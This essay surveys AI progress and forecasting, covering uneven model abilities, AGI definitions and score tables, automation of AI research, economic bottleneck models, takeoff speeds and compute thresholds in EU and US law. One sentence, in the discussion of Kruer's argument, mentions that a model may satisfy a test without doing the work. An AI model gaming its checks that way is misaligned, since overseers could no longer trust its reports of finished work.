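A newer explanation is that AI improves fastest where developers have plenty of examples to train on, or where a computer can mark the model's attempts. Text and photographs are plentiful online. In chess, mathematics and much of programming, a model can make millions of attempts and a computer can check which ones worked. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, found that models had improved at the things developers explicitly optimised them for, such as coding and vision, but found no huge improvement elsewhere.

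The programmer Jay Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues against reading too much into the Navier–Stokes result. The problem came with a complete specification that mathematicians had studied for decades, and it is unusually hard to get a false proof past the proof checker Lean. Most jobs have no such specification or checker. An expert would have to write down exactly what counts as success, or the model may find a way to satisfy the test without doing the work. Writing that specification can take more work than doing the job. Kruer says a typical processor design project has about three engineers specifying and checking for every one designing.

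This account fits the 2026 record well. A computer can test a rewritten program against the original. A wrong solution to a cipher usually produces gibberish, so it is easy to reject. The models fell short on Epoch's office tasks, where someone has to judge whether an article is good. The account also explains why robots learned to walk before they learned to tidy a kitchen. A simulator can detect whether a robot has fallen over, and a simulated fall does no damage, but simulating how cloth folds or a jar lid sticks is much harder. There is also no record of what human hands feel and do that is comparable to the text on the internet.

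Kruer's stronger claim is that models generalise only to tasks very close to the ones in their training, and that small changes cause failure. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, says that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". In one good example, described by the software engineer Kenton Varda, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out how to play tic-tac-toe with him on an online whiteboard by sending commands to the whiteboard's software, and then lost the game. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) cites this as a sign of how uneven such systems are. Tic-tac-toe has simple rules and the internet is full of advice on it, so a lack of data about the game can't fully explain the loss, but the unusual way of playing it might.

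It is hard to tell from outside how far models can generalise. Unless developers disclose what they trained on, people can attribute any failure to training that didn't cover the task and any success to training that covered something similar. The explanation based on data and feedback therefore risks fitting every result. It does differ from Moravec's in what it predicts about dexterity. If data and feedback are the deciding factor, dexterity should improve quickly once companies collect enough recordings of robots at work or build good enough simulators, despite the very long evolution of hands. If evolution's head start is the deciding factor, dexterity should stay difficult.

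The availability of data and feedback fits the order in which AI has passed humans since 2012 better than the evolutionary age of each skill does. Moravec's idea still seems right about why people are so good at movement and touch. It may also explain part of the shortage of data on these skills, because people can't put their oldest skills into words. Few could describe how they keep a glass from slipping, for example, though most people can write down the steps of long division.

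### Publishing a profile instead of a score

The common word for this pattern is jaggedness. A model may be excellent at one problem and fail at another that looks much like it. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, points out that people are jagged relative to one another too. He also explains why a single weakness matters so much in practice. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a model succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the other 30% of the time. It completes the whole job

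0.99⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 27%

of the time. If a person takes over the difficult step and always succeeds, the figure rises to 91%. Coey therefore expects employers to rearrange work into sequences made up only of steps that AI does well. The model wouldn't have to improve at all for it to start doing most of the job.

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, gives a profile of this kind. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used classification of human mental abilities. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and full marks mean matching a well-educated adult.

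| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Adding up the points raises the problem of weights again. A model could reach 90 with a zero for storing memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia that limited everything else it did. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses averages that penalise such gaps, which lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%.

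The table also leaves out some of the unevenness. It has no row for dexterity. It can show where AI is below people but not how far above them it is elsewhere, because full marks stop at the level of an educated adult. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same maximum score of 10 in mathematics as GPT-5.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Whether GPT-5's scores in these two columns are more even than GPT-4's depends on the measure. The number of zeros fell from four to one, but the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 8 points to 10. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, but the average more than doubled, so the standard deviation fell from about 100% of the average to 55%. The drop in zeros may matter for the model's usefulness, but matching people at everything depends on the lowest score, which is still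 zero.

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories. That may have changed, because models that improve over ten rounds of Earthborne Rangers must carry something over from one game to the next. But the two tests aren't equivalent, since a model could improve at a game by reading its own notes and still be unable to retain what it learned in a year at work.

Reliability has lagged behind ability. Kirgis and colleagues ran models repeatedly on the same questions from a test of reasoning and web search. Newer models were much more accurate, but their overall consistency had not improved and trended very slightly downward. Their outcomes had become more consistent, though this improvement was smaller than the gain in accuracy. The models still varied from one attempt to the next in how they reached an answer and how much it cost. That was in March, before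 the current models came out.

The choice of tests can distort this picture in both directions. Researchers designing new tests look for tasks that current models fail, so they will keep publishing new weaknesses as long as they can find them. Developers train models to do well on familiar tests, which can close the gaps those tests measure but leave similar gaps open. To find out whether AI's abilities are becoming more even, someone would have to choose a broad list of tasks in advance, keep some of them secret, and give the whole list to people and to each new model. Hendrycks and colleagues' list is a start, but their paper scored only two models, both now old.

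## Choosing the threshold that counts

A model that can't store long-term memories falls short of an educated adult, but a research laboratory may still find it very useful, because it can work from notes. Forecasters can therefore give different dates for "advanced AI" simply because they are forecasting different events. Most forecasts are about one of these four:

| Target | What AI has to do | What it can lack |
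|---|---|---|
| Match a typical adult | Every kind of mental task, at an ordinary level | Professional expertise and, in most versions, physical skills |
| Automate AI research | Write code, design experiments and judge which are worth running | Hands, and most knowledge from outside the field |
| Automate science | All the work that speeds up science and technology, including laboratory work | Skills that research doesn't use, such as selling houses |
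| Change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did | A large share of paid work, cheaply and reliably enough that employers use it | Any single system that has all the abilities |

### Matching an adult at everything

The definition in Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialised know-how. Meeting it would not show that an AI can do any particular job, since most well-educated adults can't design a drug or a neural network. A system that could design both would still lose points if it couldn't follow a long film or keep a musical beat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the uneven systems of 2025 fail this test because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities.

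Other versions use different people as the standard. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described the goal as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which includes the work of experts in every field. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both versions, arguing in part that human abilities aren't very general. It favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

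Even "typical" can be a demanding standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and describes one profile in which a system beats the median person on all ten. Most people would fail that test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on every one. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the figure is one in eleven. A forecaster who wants the threshold to describe an ordinary person has to let strengths make up for weaknesses, which again means choosing how much weight to give each faculty.

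### Automating research

AI research needs a much narrower set of abilities. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think companies may automate it before most other work. It happens mainly on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. (Their group includes the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.)

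Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The remaining work may be harder. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky proposed a broader target called PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. He chose it partly to avoid arguments about general intelligence, because he thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

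PASTA could be a collection of systems. One might write papers, another check them for errors and a third design manufacturing processes, while "manager" systems divide up the work. None of them would need a humanlike mix of abilities. Karnofsky also gave this as a reason Cotra's dates might be too late, since companies might assemble such a collection without paying for one extremely expensive training run.

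Much of science involves more than thinking, though. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* examines 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. AI could direct human technicians instead, but then the number of technicians would limit the pace. Epoch AI therefore expects AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can take over science.

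This objection is a good one against an early date for PASTA, but it is weaker against an early date for automating AI research, which doesn't require tissue samples. AI could automate AI research years before it automates science as a whole. Science as a whole can't be automated first, because it includes AI research.

### Changing the economy

The economic target depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do. In a 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He expected its use to take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%, because workers would resist, governments would be cautious and new technologies usually spread slowly. AI could therefore match people at every cognitive task for years before growth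 reached the 30% a year in Cotra's definition.

The economy could also change before any one system matches a person, if many specialised systems each take over a different kind of work. Epoch AI considers automating ordinary work a more important route to that change than automating research. US output per hour grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Epoch AI attributes only about 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. But these figures describe research at its present scale and are less informative about an economy with a thousand times as many researchers.

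### When the weakest skill sets the pace

If a job requires every one of its tasks, doing some of them infinitely fast won't make the whole job infinitely fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this with a standard formula from economics:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to

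1/Y = Σ 1/Yᵢ

Suppose a project consists of programming and testing, and each has an output of 2. Total output is then 1. If AI makes programming unlimited, total output rises only to 2. If all the programmers then move to testing and double its output, total output reaches 4 and stays there until someone speeds up testing.

A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

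Jones and Tonetti simulated the future under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If AI lets the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines take over the last tasks that depend on people. Both simulations base the pace of automation on past decades, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year. The results support the claim that the remaining tasks matter better than they support the claim that an explosion must wait until 2060.

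The same reasoning applies to research. In Davidson's version, if AI takes over a share x of the tasks and people move to the rest, the work speeds up by a factor of at least

1 ÷ (1 − x)

and at most the cube of that, if AI labour is unlimited and his best guess about the strength of the bottleneck is right. Automating half the tasks makes research two to eight times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI has to take over somewhere between 54% and 90% of the tasks. A forecaster who expects a tenfold speedup therefore doesn't have to predict when AI will master the last task, but does need to know how badly the unautomated ones hold up the others.

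### Whether strength in research is enough

Chan and colleagues describe how AI could transform the world starting from a narrow set of abilities. Once AI can do expert-level AI research at about the running cost of today's systems, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The better algorithms they found would let the same computers run even more of these researchers, which would strengthen the feedback loop that the AI Futures Project simulates. AI would not need every human ability at the outset, because its research could supply many of the missing ones.

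Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on r, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the automated workforce then grows fast enough to make up for good ideas getting harder to find, and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

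A shortage of computing could also hold back the loop, because researchers need it to run experiments, and Epoch AI doubts that more thinking can replace it for long. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI calculates that a value that low in AI research would stop the loop before efficiency had risen even tenfold, but nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Chan and colleagues also mention other obstacles, such as training runs that last months and slow feedback from the physical world in fields such as biology.

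Epoch AI also argued that companies had already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. METR weakened that argument when it later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, though one doubling is still far from an explosion.

Economists disagree about whether partial automation could be enough to cause explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree largely about how long each one lasts.

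The case for research alone looks strongest for abilities that a program can practise and test on a computer. It is weaker for dexterity or medicine, where even a million excellent researchers would have to wait for robots and patients. This is one reason forecasts can look further apart than they are. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for AI that outdoes human AI researchers, while Jones and Tonetti's 2.5% for 2075 is a rate of economic growth, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

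### From 20% of tasks to all of them

A forecaster can also replace the single threshold with a range. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts if organisations could profitably adopt the AI within a year if they made it a priority, and if there is enough computing power to run all the copies needed.

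His range starts at 20% of tasks, a somewhat arbitrary choice. Starting at 5% might reflect a single success such as driverless cars, while by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. In his central case, training AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training AI that can do all of them takes 10³⁶. The model fills in the requirements between those two points.

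The length of the transition depends on how wide this gap is and how fast effective compute grows. Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, or 3.2-fold, without any help from AI. Crossing four orders of magnitude then takes 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. Davidson thought the gap could be from one to eight orders of magnitude. The table also shows the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI's figures imply and the 90-fold growth that Anthropic's recent scores would correspond to.

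| Width of the gap | 3.2-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year | 90-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |

Growth probably wouldn't stay constant, because AI that can do more tasks also speeds up research. Suppose it starts at half an order of magnitude a year and doubles after each order of magnitude gained. Four orders of magnitude then take

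2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75 years

instead of eight. Davidson's full simulation of the central case took about 12 years without automation, because it included more delays, and about 5 with it. When he varied all the inputs, the median was 3 years.

The least certain part of the estimate is how much more training compute AI would need to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size might be enough, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests a gap of only about two orders of magnitude. Among people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points, so by a "heroic" extrapolation, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points.

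Davidson pointed out that using brains as evidence assumes intelligence is a single dimension. If AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others, it could do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, but the methods used did not bring them close to doing the rest. On the other hand, the tasks within a job depend heavily on one another, so AI that could take over 20% of them without much reorganisation might be nearly able to do the whole job.

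The range improves on a single date for human-level AI because it allows for a long period in which AI can do a great deal but not everything. But the model still makes every ability depend on effective compute and doesn't include data or training environments as separate requirements. If the last tasks require data that nobody has collected, more computing power won't enable AI to do them by the predicted date.

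### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have also used compute as a stand-in for capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning it is about as capable as the most advanced models. Its developer has to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as test results and the number of users.

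These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine developers a year later. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules. The Commission can change it without a new law, but the Act has no formula for raising it automatically. One group of researchers has recommended 10²⁶.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states have since adopted the figure:

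- **California:** A law in effect since January 2026 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.
- **New York:** The governor signed a law with the same compute figure in December 2025. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

That same December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

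By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might have been, and the total is certainly higher now. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI estimated some of the figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, is at almost a hundred times the European threshold of 10²⁵.

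Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that such thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Newer, smaller models often outperform older, larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, released seven months earlier, with about a fifth as much training compute. Developers can also improve a finished model without adding much to its training compute. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

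That same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI policy, defended compute as a first filter. Regulators can't test every model thoroughly, so they need an easy way to decide which ones to examine. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. A high threshold also spares small companies and universities from scrutiny. Heim and Koessler agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine what a developer has to do about a model's risks.

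The defence works well against the complaint that harmless models exceed the threshold, since a closer look can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because a filter gives regulators no reason to examine them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would keep the list of models manageable but let more dangerous models escape review. Regulators also depend on developers' own figures, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them. Neither threshold counts the compute a customer uses to run thousands of copies of a finished model.
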